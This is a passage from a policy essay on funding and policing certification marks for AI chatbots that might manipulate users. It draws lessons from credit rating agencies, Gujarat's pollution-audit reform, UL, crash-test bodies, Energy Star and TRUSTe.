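When buyers pay for certification, sellers of good products charge a high price and sellers of bad ones sometimes imitate them. A buyer who sees a high price sometimes pays for a test, but if she doesn't, she learns nothing more. Buyers want tests most when they are most uncertain, so the certifier sets a fee that keeps the market as opaque as possible. Stahl and Strausz conclude that charging sellers gives buyers more information, though tests for buyers may do more good if a subsidy brings the price of a test below its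 cost.

The argument has less force for a new AI mark because most honest companies will not have the mark in the first few years, so subscribers can infer little from its absence. Stahl and Strausz also assume that the certifier reports truthfully, and they deliberately leave capture out of their analysis. They note that sellers can interfere with a test whoever pays for it. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest used to order samples from manufacturers, but it found that manufacturers were manipulating the samples and now buys from shops. Testing chatbots through covert accounts serves the same purpose.

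Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, add that a company may not fully know the quality of its own product. In their model, a monopoly certifier fully reveals what the company already believes, but its tests provide less new information than they could.

A certifier can find out how confident sellers are without a test, by offering a range of certificates at different prices and seeing which one each seller chooses. The certifier can keep all the value this creates. Informative tests are less profitable because confident sellers expect to do well on them. If the certifier offers a good test cheaply to doubtful sellers, confident sellers will choose it too, unless the certifier leaves them a larger share of the gains. In one worked example, the certifier earns the most by running no informative tests.

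An AI company that does not know its chatbot is manipulative may therefore pay a high price for a certificate from which subscribers can learn how confident the company is, but not how the chatbot behaves. The model assumes an honest monopoly certifier that charges the same price whatever a test finds, so it does not describe every scheme. Still, it gives the owner of a standard good reason to set the minimum number and type of test conversations instead of letting the certifier choose them.

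### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA as the highest grade. Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, often for ratings of the same bonds.

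Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this overlap to compare ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The rise cut borrowing costs by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

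The rise alone does not prove that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P may have been too strict before. But its ratings rose only for bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond's credit quality was lower. That pattern is hard to explain as a general correction of overly strict ratings.

Leniency may also build up slowly. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. One explanation is that these companies learned how to present themselves to the agency. Investors partly adjusted for this by paying less for their bonds. Chatbot subscribers probably couldn't make a similar adjustment, because they are unlikely to know how long a company has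 used the same certifier.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

The agencies' best-known failure involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many loans or bonds and divide the income into slices. Losses hit the lowest slice first, so the top slice can be much safer than the loans behind it. Many CDOs held securities backed by mortgages.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared an unnamed rating agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. In a 2009 draft, they reported that the model supported an AAA rating for 63.4% of the average CDO, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. The agency raised the AAA share most for the CDOs that did worst on the model, from 42.6% to 69.4% in the bottom fifth, and made almost no adjustment in the top fifth.

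The agencies said they also considered factors outside their models, such as insurance and the manager's experience, but these explained little of the adjustments. If the agencies had used useful information that their models left out, the CDOs they favoured should have done better than the models predicted. Instead, CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

The agency had also relaxed a basic requirement. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next category down. When the adjustments are also counted, the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, the lowest investment-grade category. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings remained. Across the whole market for such securities, *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 11,000 downgrades of securities once rated AAA.

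None of this proves that the agency was trying to please its clients. Griffin and Tang concede that a factor they did not measure could explain the adjustments. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found no evidence that the agency had compromised its standards for issuers.

But issuers did have considerable leverage over the agencies. A CDO's prospectus typically made a particular rating a condition of the sale. If the bank arranging the deal could not agree with an agency, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. Banks also had free access to the agencies' software, so they could estimate a rating before applying and redesign the deal to get the rating they wanted. Similarly, an AI company that knows the certifier's test prompts can test its product in advance and adjust it to pass.

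### The defence from reputation

Credit rating agencies have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest. In a statement for SEC hearings in 2002, Standard & Poor's said investors accepted its ratings because of its track record and reputation. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* summarises the wider argument that no fee could be worth the risk of losing investors' confidence, because a rating business depends so heavily on it.

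Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. They tested whether the bond market had anticipated downgrades as it would if the agencies were protecting their clients, and concluded that the agencies' concern for reputation mattered more than the incentive to protect clients.

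The honesty condition suggests how reputation could keep ratings honest for ordinary bonds but not for CDOs. An agency rates the bonds of thousands of companies, so most supply only a small share of its profit. Defaults are public, and investors can judge the ratings against decades of records. CDOs were newer and more complicated, and a bank that arranged many of them was a much more valuable client. The agencies could also collect fees for years before heavy losses revealed the mistakes in their ratings.

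Exposure in the crisis did not put Moody's and S&P out of business either, and they still dominate the industry. If exposure costs a certifier only a tenth of its future profits, the limit in the example falls from $360,000 to $36,000.

A certifier of AI products would resemble an agency rating collateralized debt obligations. The products are new and complicated, a few clients could supply much of the certifier's profit, and manipulation leads to no event like a default that would eventually expose a bad rating. Concern for its reputation will probably keep the certifier strict only if someone independent regularly repeats its tests and publishes the results.

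Going back to charging the people who rely on the ratings would be difficult. *Rating Agencies* (Smith and Walter, 2001) argues that commercial agencies could feasibly earn income only from issuers, because the ratings were public. A certification mark on a chatbot also has to be public to be useful, so few people would pay to see it.

Buyers can want a particular result too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors are biased towards the positions those investors hold, though scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Similarly, an employer that has just bought a chatbot for 10,000 staff would probably prefer not to learn that the chatbot manipulates them.

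## Ways of paying and appointing certifiers that kept them honest

A certifier has less reason to please a client that cannot choose the certifier, set its fee or count on a false report going unnoticed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of an experiment in which the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and a team of economists tested all three restrictions on the client at once.

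### How auditors behaved when factories hired them

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the original rules, each factory hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. The rules included safeguards that a certification scheme might adopt. Auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

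These safeguards did not work. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers checked the auditors' readings by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. A reading just below the limit lets the client pass without looking suspiciously good. Auditors also gave such readings to some very clean factories, perhaps because inventing a number was cheaper than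 measuring one.

The owner of an AI standard could look for the same pattern. If the pass mark allows 3 violations in 300 conversations and certifiers keep reporting exactly 2 or 3, they may be misreporting results. Companies that adjust their products until they barely pass would produce a similar cluster, so only repeat tests can distinguish the two explanations. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings did not cluster below the limit, which ruled out the possibility that companies had adjusted to barely pass.

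### The reform and what it changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

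| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new system, so the improvement was not simply a result of better auditors replacing worse ones.

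About six months after the last audit, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

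Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. That is a reason to make sure companies lose something they value if they fail the audit for an AI mark.

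### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, because 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. But there is some evidence that the accuracy bonus itself had an effect. When it began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. The researchers had not randomised the bonus's timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but nothing similar happened under the old system.

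The evidence that the repeat measurements improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at factories under the old system, where they had not previously expected checks. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the results, since audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income and still reported differently in each.

The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment, so the case for it rests on how it works together with checks and a higher fee. If factories can choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with occasional checks. Without checks, an auditor can take a side payment on top of the higher fee. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to invent readings.

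Doubling government inspections from two to four a year did not achieve the same result. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers' report to the study's funder, describes this parallel test. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the court that had created the audit system also had to agree, and that took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and factories have paid a fixed price. In the experiment, the researchers raised the money themselves, so the results do not show how well a pool works when the audited companies pay into it.

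The regulator did not keep the repeat measurements. 3ie, which funded the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials in 2019 were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to check them on site. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Without repeat measurements, the regulator also could not pay accuracy bonuses like those in the experiment.

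Random assignment lasted longer. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) records that the regulator planned to use it again for the 2020–21 audits. But the audit reports were still poor. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 of them for a 2022 report on air pollution. Only six gave the total amount of pollution emitted. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of the 2022 report, notes that the public could not see the audits and describes mismatches between auditors' readings and the regulator's own data. Mismatches can have innocent causes, since emissions vary from day to day, but a repeat measurement soon after each audit would have helped to explain them.

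Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. But another clause lets auditors take work from the owner of the project they will audit, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on an Indian law blog, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

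Repeat checks are easy to abandon because they cost money and few people notice when they stop. An AI scheme should therefore set aside the money for them before the year begins and publish how many it carries out.

### Insurers and the UL mark

Insurers that must pay when a product fails have a reason to fund strict tests. In 1894, the electrical inspector William Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes "modest support" from two fire insurers' organisations. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark now appears on billions of electrical and other products.

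Underwriters Laboratories first tested an asbestos paper that the manufacturer said would neither burn nor absorb water. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, recounts that the paper did not burn but did absorb water, so the laboratory found it unsuitable as insulation. The insurers had no reason to want a more favorable result, because they would have had to pay for the fires. From 1905, the laboratory also inspected factories to check that approved products still met the requirements.

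The insurers stopped funding UL directly after 22 years, when manufacturers' fees could cover its costs. UL has relied on those fees for more than a century, and at first it stayed strict. Electric irons went on sale in 1912, and early models often caused fires. UL did not approve an electric iron until 1926, ten years after manufacturers had begun to cover its costs.

Several things probably helped keep UL honest. Fires are visible, and investigators can often trace them to a product. Insurers and building inspectors continued to look for the UL mark, so a manufacturer could not easily do without it. UL also gained many clients, more than 80,000 by 2024, so few of them could do it much damage by leaving, which made the honesty condition easier to meet.

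UL has since become more commercial. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, reported that UL became a for-profit corporation on 1 January 2012, after a year of acquisitions that included its largest ever, for $275 million. UL now consists of three organisations (UL Research Institutes, *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands*, 2022). One does research, one writes standards, and UL Solutions sells tests and certification.

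The organisation that writes the standards also controls UL Solutions, the company that sells the tests. It sold shares in UL Solutions for $975 million in December 2025 and kept 94.3% of the votes, according to the company's *Prospectus Supplement* (2025). The organisation therefore gains when certification becomes more profitable, a conflict of interest that the owner of an AI standard should avoid. UL Solutions also sells advice and software to companies that need certification. It keeps about 99% of its 500 largest customers, but that figure doesn't show whether they stay because they trust the tests, need the mark or rarely fail.

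None of this shows that UL's tests have become lenient. But UL's honesty alone is not enough reason to expect an AI certifier to stay honest, because manipulation doesn't leave physical evidence for investigators to examine, as a kitchen fire does.

### Insurers and crash tests

American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still pay for it. It crash-tests cars and publishes the results, whether or not the manufacturer wants a rating. Insurers save money when fewer people are hurt, and they share the cost of the institute, so no single insurer or car maker can easily threaten its budget.

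The main difficulty has been that car makers design for the test. In 2012, the IIHS introduced a crash in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 cars performed acceptably, and manufacturers soon strengthened their designs. The IIHS then tried the same crash on the passenger's side. In 2016, it tested seven small sport utility vehicles that had all earned the top rating for protecting the driver, and only one protected the passenger as well. Because the institute is independent, it could publish this embarrassing result and add a passenger-side rating. An AI tester should expect similar behaviour. A chatbot might stop using guilt in conversations about subscriptions, which the test covers, but keep using it in conversations about donations.

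### Readers who pay for tests

Consumer Reports, which wrote the finance standard discussed earlier, has tested products since 1936. It takes no advertising and buys its test products anonymously from ordinary shops. Readers fund much of the work through subscriptions and donations, and grants fund some of it. A manufacturer that gets a bad review cannot retaliate by withdrawing advertising or send a specially prepared sample for the next test.

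A company can still sue over a bad rating. Suzuki sued Consumer Reports in 1996 for claiming that one of Suzuki's cars tipped over too easily, and the case lasted until 2004. A small organisation that rated chatbots might not be able to afford eight years of legal fees, even if it eventually won.

Independence does not prevent mistakes either. In January 2007, Consumer Reports announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested had failed, some disastrously. It withdrew the article within two weeks, after the American road safety regulator found that the side-impact tests had simulated a much faster crash than the article described. Consumer Reports had no commercial reason to make the seats look bad. The regulator found the error quickly because it had the expertise and equipment to check the work, which is an argument for repeating even an honest certifier's tests.

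Reader funding is hard to sustain because few people pay for results they can see for free, which also made it hard for rating agencies to go back to charging investors. Consumer Reports sells advice on thousands of products, so a subscriber who wants advice on washing machines also helps pay for tests of financial apps. A body that rated only chatbots for manipulation would have little other advice to sell to fund its tests.

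### Governments, motoring clubs and Euro NCAP

The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, gives cars up to five stars for safety. Its members include governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and an insurers' research centre. These members want different things, so a car maker would have trouble winning over all of them.

When the crash-test programme Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, car makers complained that the criteria were so severe that no car could ever earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 earned four stars that July, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five. Companies that expect to fail a test may well call it impossible, so the owner of an AI standard should check such complaints, for example by finding out whether any product on the market already passes.

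Euro NCAP tightens its car safety tests every few years because otherwise nearly every new car would eventually earn five stars. It announces the changes in advance and dates each rating. The Renault Zoe earned five stars in 2013 and none in 2021. By then the tests were harder, and Renault had also replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. With a permanent rating, the Zoe would have kept its five stars despite both changes.

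Manufacturers have become more involved in Euro NCAP over time and can now sponsor tests of their own cars. This brings back some of the dangers of having the client pay the certifier. Euro NCAP limits these dangers by controlling how the cars are selected and by using the same published procedures whoever pays. Its members can also sponsor a test of a car whose maker would rather it weren't tested.

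| Arrangement | Who pays | What protected independence | What strained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL, early years | Fire insurers | Insurers paid for fires | Their support ended after 22 years |
| UL today | Manufacturers | Many clients, visible failures | Profit motive, sale of advice |
| IIHS | Car insurers | Insurers save when fewer people are hurt | Cars designed for the test |
| Consumer Reports | Readers, donors and grants | No advertising, anonymous purchases | Lawsuits, errors, free access to results |
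| Euro NCAP | Members and manufacturers | Members with different interests, dated ratings | Car makers' attacks and sponsorship |

### Would insurers pay to prevent manipulation?

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) notes that some insurers began to offer dedicated AI liability policies in 2025 and 2026, with limits in the tens of millions. But some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

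The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in 2025, combines insurance with certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a business or its customers. Independent auditors check agents against the standard, and companies that meet it can buy insurance against some kinds of agent failure.

AIUC-1 covers only part of manipulation. The requirements published in 2025 are grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Companies must prevent harmful outputs, including deception, so an auditor could object to an invented discount. But there is no separate requirement against exploiting customers' fears or steering them towards a sponsor's product. An agent could therefore be certified without being tested for whether it pressures lonely or anxious customers.

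*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that because insurers need to price risk accurately, exaggerating a product's safety becomes less attractive. This holds for losses that lead to claims, such as the obvious loss when an agent deletes a customer's database. But the woman who pays $240 a year for a fitness plan she does not need is unlikely to make a claim, and her payments may even make the insured company look healthier.

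An insurer's money does not make a certificate informative unless the insurer also examines what it insures. Bauer shows this in a model of professional firms that promise to compensate clients if they fail to catch an AI system's errors. Competent firms can make this promise more cheaply than incompetent ones, because they expect to pay out less often. The range of contracts for which the promise separates the two kinds of firm is proportional to

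W + (1 + λ)qK,

where W is the firm's own money at stake, K is the most the insurer will pay, q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how competent the firm is, and λ is the insurer's markup. Suppose the firm puts up $1 million, the insurer offers $50 million and the markup is 20%. If the insurer never looks, the total is still only $1 million. If its audit has a 10% chance of revealing the truth, the total rises to 1 + 1.2 × 0.1 × 50 = $7 million.

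In the model, the range also shrinks in proportion to the chance that a client can prove a failure, which is very small for manipulation. Insurers will probably start testing for manipulation only when it costs them money, for example if courts award damages to large groups of manipulated customers and the company's policy covers those damages.

### A pool funded by a levy

The Gujarat reform is a more direct model. Companies that want the mark would pay into a common pool, and its manager would assign certifiers at random and pay them a fixed fee. For one in five products, a second certifier would repeat the test on the same version within days.

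Certifiers need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes a lot of work, assignments could last longer than a year. Two or three years seems reasonable for complicated AI products, as long as the company has no say in choosing the next certifier.

The pool could also pay accuracy bonuses, but it would have to average over several products. Suppose a chatbot manipulates users in 1% of conversations. An honest test of 3,000 conversations would find about 30 cases, though 20 or 40 would not be very surprising. A certifier that hides half of them would report about 15, which might be bad luck on one product. Over eight such products, it would report about 120 cases where the repeat tests find about 240, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain.

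Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. This is hard to do with a factory's emissions but easier with chatbots. The pool's manager could build a small app that uses known sales tricks and submit it under an invented company name to find out which certifiers are careless or dishonest enough to pass it.

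Here is what such a scheme might cost for 200 products. All the prices are assumptions, since nobody has run one.

| Cost of one full test | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Automated conversations and AI judge | 3,000 at $0.50 | $1,500 |
| Covert accounts | 600 at $30 | $18,000 |
| Conversations held by trained testers | 300 hours at $50 | $15,000 |
| Panel that reads flagged conversations | 160 hours at $50 | $8,000 |
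| Inspection of company records | 20 specialist days at $1,200 | $24,000 |
| Overheads and profit | 20% of the above | $13,300 |
| Total | | $79,800 |

At a fixed fee of $80,000 per test, testing each of the 200 products once a year would cost $16 million. Repeating 40 of the tests would add $3.2 million, and ten staff and some legal help might cost another $2 million. The total is $21.2 million, or $106,000 per product. If the products' combined revenue is $10 billion a year, a levy of about 0.21% would cover it.

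Most companies could afford that. A fitness company with 50,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would owe about $25,000 a year, or 4 cents per subscriber per month. In the earlier example, the mark was worth up to $4 a month per subscriber to an honest company. An app with 1,000 subscribers would owe about $500 a year. If every product paid an equal share of the cost instead, the small app would owe almost $9 a month per subscriber and would have to go without the mark.

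The estimate depends most on the number of tests. If frequent updates meant every product needed four full tests a year, the total would rise to $78.8 million and the levy to about 0.8%.

Cheap entry could also leave the pool short of money. Another 1,000 apps of the smallest size would add $96 million in testing and retesting costs but contribute only about $500,000. The pool would need to charge a minimum fee or give small products a shorter test and a certificate that claims less.

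Large companies pose the opposite problem. A company that earns a third of the total revenue would pay about $7 million a year. It could no longer threaten its certifier, but it could threaten to leave the scheme, which would remove a third of the budget. The manager might then choose an easier test or a friendlier appeals panel. The pool could cap each company's contribution at 10% of the budget, which in this example would raise the levy for everyone else to about 0.29%. It could also require companies to commit for several years and keep a reserve large enough to survive a departure.

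Random assignment does not make the pool's manager honest, and the second certifiers might eventually start to protect the first. Duflo and colleagues raise a similar worry about Gujarat, where the experiment lasted only two years. The pool should therefore publish how it assigns certifiers and how often each one's results differ from the repeat tests. Companies should not have a majority on the pool's board, even though they fund it.

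### Ratings that companies did not ask for

An independent organisation could instead rate the most popular chatbots without waiting for companies to apply. This avoids adverse selection, because a manipulative company cannot escape a bad rating by not applying. Companies also would not pay a fee that they could threaten to withdraw.

These ratings would also be cheaper. The test in the table costs about $51,000 without the inspection of company records, so rating 20 chatbots each year would cost roughly $1 million, plus staff and lawyers. A foundation, a government or a group of consumer organisations could pay for this. Several funders would be better than one, since a government might not welcome a bad rating for a chatbot made by a company it wants to attract.

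But a tester without access to company records would miss some manipulation, such as undisclosed steering towards products that earn the company more. Companies could also close the tester's accounts or sue her for breaking their terms of use. The ratings should therefore show separately what the tester could not check, so that a company gains nothing by refusing to cooperate.

Uninvited ratings could work alongside a mark. If 10 of 20 rated chatbots carried the mark and manipulated users as often as the other 10, buyers would learn that the mark meant little. The organisation that runs the ratings should not depend on the certifiers or the standard owner for money, because it would then have a reason to withhold such a result.

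## Keeping the mark true after it has been awarded

A chatbot that deserved its mark when it was certified may be manipulating people a few months later, so the standard owner has to keep checking certified products and withdraw the mark from those that no longer qualify. These checks, known as surveillance, help only if the first award was sound and someone acts on the results. Earlier schemes have failed at each stage, from certifying products that did not exist to dismissing thousands of complaints.

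### Applicants that did not exist

In March 2010, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that it had tested the Energy Star label by inventing four manufacturers and applying for the label for 20 imaginary products. Fifteen received it, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an "air cleaner" that was a space heater with a feather duster and strips of fly paper attached. The programme rejected two products and never responded about the other three. Real companies that found two of the invented manufacturers through Energy Star's list contacted them to buy their products.

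The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, which ran Energy Star, had mostly trusted manufacturers' own figures. They pointed out that 98% of the real products in a recent review had met the requirements. That is plausible, since any manufacturer can buy a rival's refrigerator and measure how much electricity it uses. Rivals cannot check a chatbot for manipulation nearly as easily, so an AI certifier could not rely on them to keep applicants honest.

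Within weeks, the agencies stopped approving products automatically and began to require laboratory reports. From January 2011, an independent certifier had to approve each product before it could carry the label, and certifiers had to retest at least 10% of the models every year.

A fictitious AI company would be even easier to set up than a fictitious alarm clock maker, because a website and a rented language model are enough to produce a working chatbot. A certifier should find out who owns the applicant, subscribe as an ordinary customer, and confirm that it is testing the same version subscribers get.

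### Reports that nobody may have checked

A real applicant can still submit fabricated evidence. That is the accusation against Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports. These reports give an independent accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data, and business customers often insist on seeing one before they buy.

In March 2026, an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the start-up of supplying fake evidence and drafting the conclusions that auditors then signed. DeepDelver's employer had received ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work. The start-up had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the employer threatened to go elsewhere.

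Much of the case rests on 494 leaked reports. WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, writes in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that 493 of them were nearly identical apart from the client's name and logo. All 259 "Type II" reports, which are supposed to cover how security worked over a period of months, had the same conclusion with the same typo. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* describes the finding more narrowly, as one identical passage in 493 reports.

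Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent auditors test the evidence and issue the final reports, that its pre-filled documents are only templates, and that reports based on the same standard share wording. The last point is fair, but DeepDelver alleges that unrelated companies' test data contained the same random keystrokes and that conclusions were complete before clients had sent in any evidence, which would be harder to explain. However, Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes the leaked files as drafts. If they were, auditors could have replaced those passages later, and only the final reports would show whether they did.

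The affair had consequences before anyone settled that question. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, ended their relationship. According to WeMoral, in April the founders apologised for the inconvenience, offered customers free new audits and blamed the leak on a malicious actor. A story on ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reports that one lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI, names Delve as a defendant. Delve had certified another defendant's compliance with industry standards, though this does not show that a better audit would have prevented the breach.

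The accounting profession also responded. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the American Institute of CPAs told its reviewers that audits with identical reports, risk assessments and testing procedures do not meet professional standards if the auditor has not adapted the work to the client. Auditors had already complained in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* that software companies' promises of speed were pushing accounting firms to cut corners.

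These reviews can come late. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* explains that a new accounting firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it joins the review programme. A firm that signs whatever it receives could issue hundreds of reports in that time. The accreditation body for an AI mark should therefore read some of a new certifier's first ten reports. It should also use software to check every report for repeated test results, which would take minutes. Transcripts should differ between two chatbots, even though the description of the test method may well be the same.

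### Certified websites that were worse than the rest

A certifier that checks little invites adverse selection. The best evidence comes from TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that carried the seal with about half a million others, using a large American internet provider's list of popular sites.

Visitors could not see how the sites really behaved, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software typed a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. Edelman then made the same comparison for BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau.

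| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A mark gives buyers good news only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In symbols, it requires

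P(mark | trustworthy) > P(mark | untrustworthy).

TRUSTe's seal was a poor guide to which sites were trustworthy. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. It was also significant when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of text.

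TRUSTe's membership had also deteriorated. None of its 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (This is lower than 5.4% because it covers all members, including sites not on the internet provider's list.) Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. The pattern still suggests how an empty seal can survive for years. Respectable early members give it a good reputation, and later members benefit from that reputation until the public learns that the seal is unreliable.

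TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor's ratings, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes condemned sites unfairly. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The objection that SiteAdvisor used the wrong measure is partly right. TRUSTe required sites to disclose what they did with personal data and to offer a choice, but a site could do both and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. A single sign-up at one certified site, Maxmoolah, led to 485 emails a week. To that extent, the fault lay in a standard that required too little. But visitors who saw the seal next to a form probably took it to mean that the form was safe to fill in, and SiteAdvisor's measure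 was the right one for checking that.

BBBOnline checked applicants more strictly than TRUSTe and did better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record, and BBBOnline examined them in detail, whereas TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants wrote about themselves. But BBBOnline's advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. At the general rate, about 7 of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 7% of the time.

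BBBOnline also attracted few companies. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants. TRUSTe, whose seal was looser, had 1,554 members at the start of 2006. Whoever owns the standard behind an AI mark should therefore have enough certifiers before demand arrives, so that careful companies do not wait months while careless ones buy an easier mark.

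### Annual reviews that did not take place

TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every certified company once a year. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading business claims, announced that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let companies keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008.

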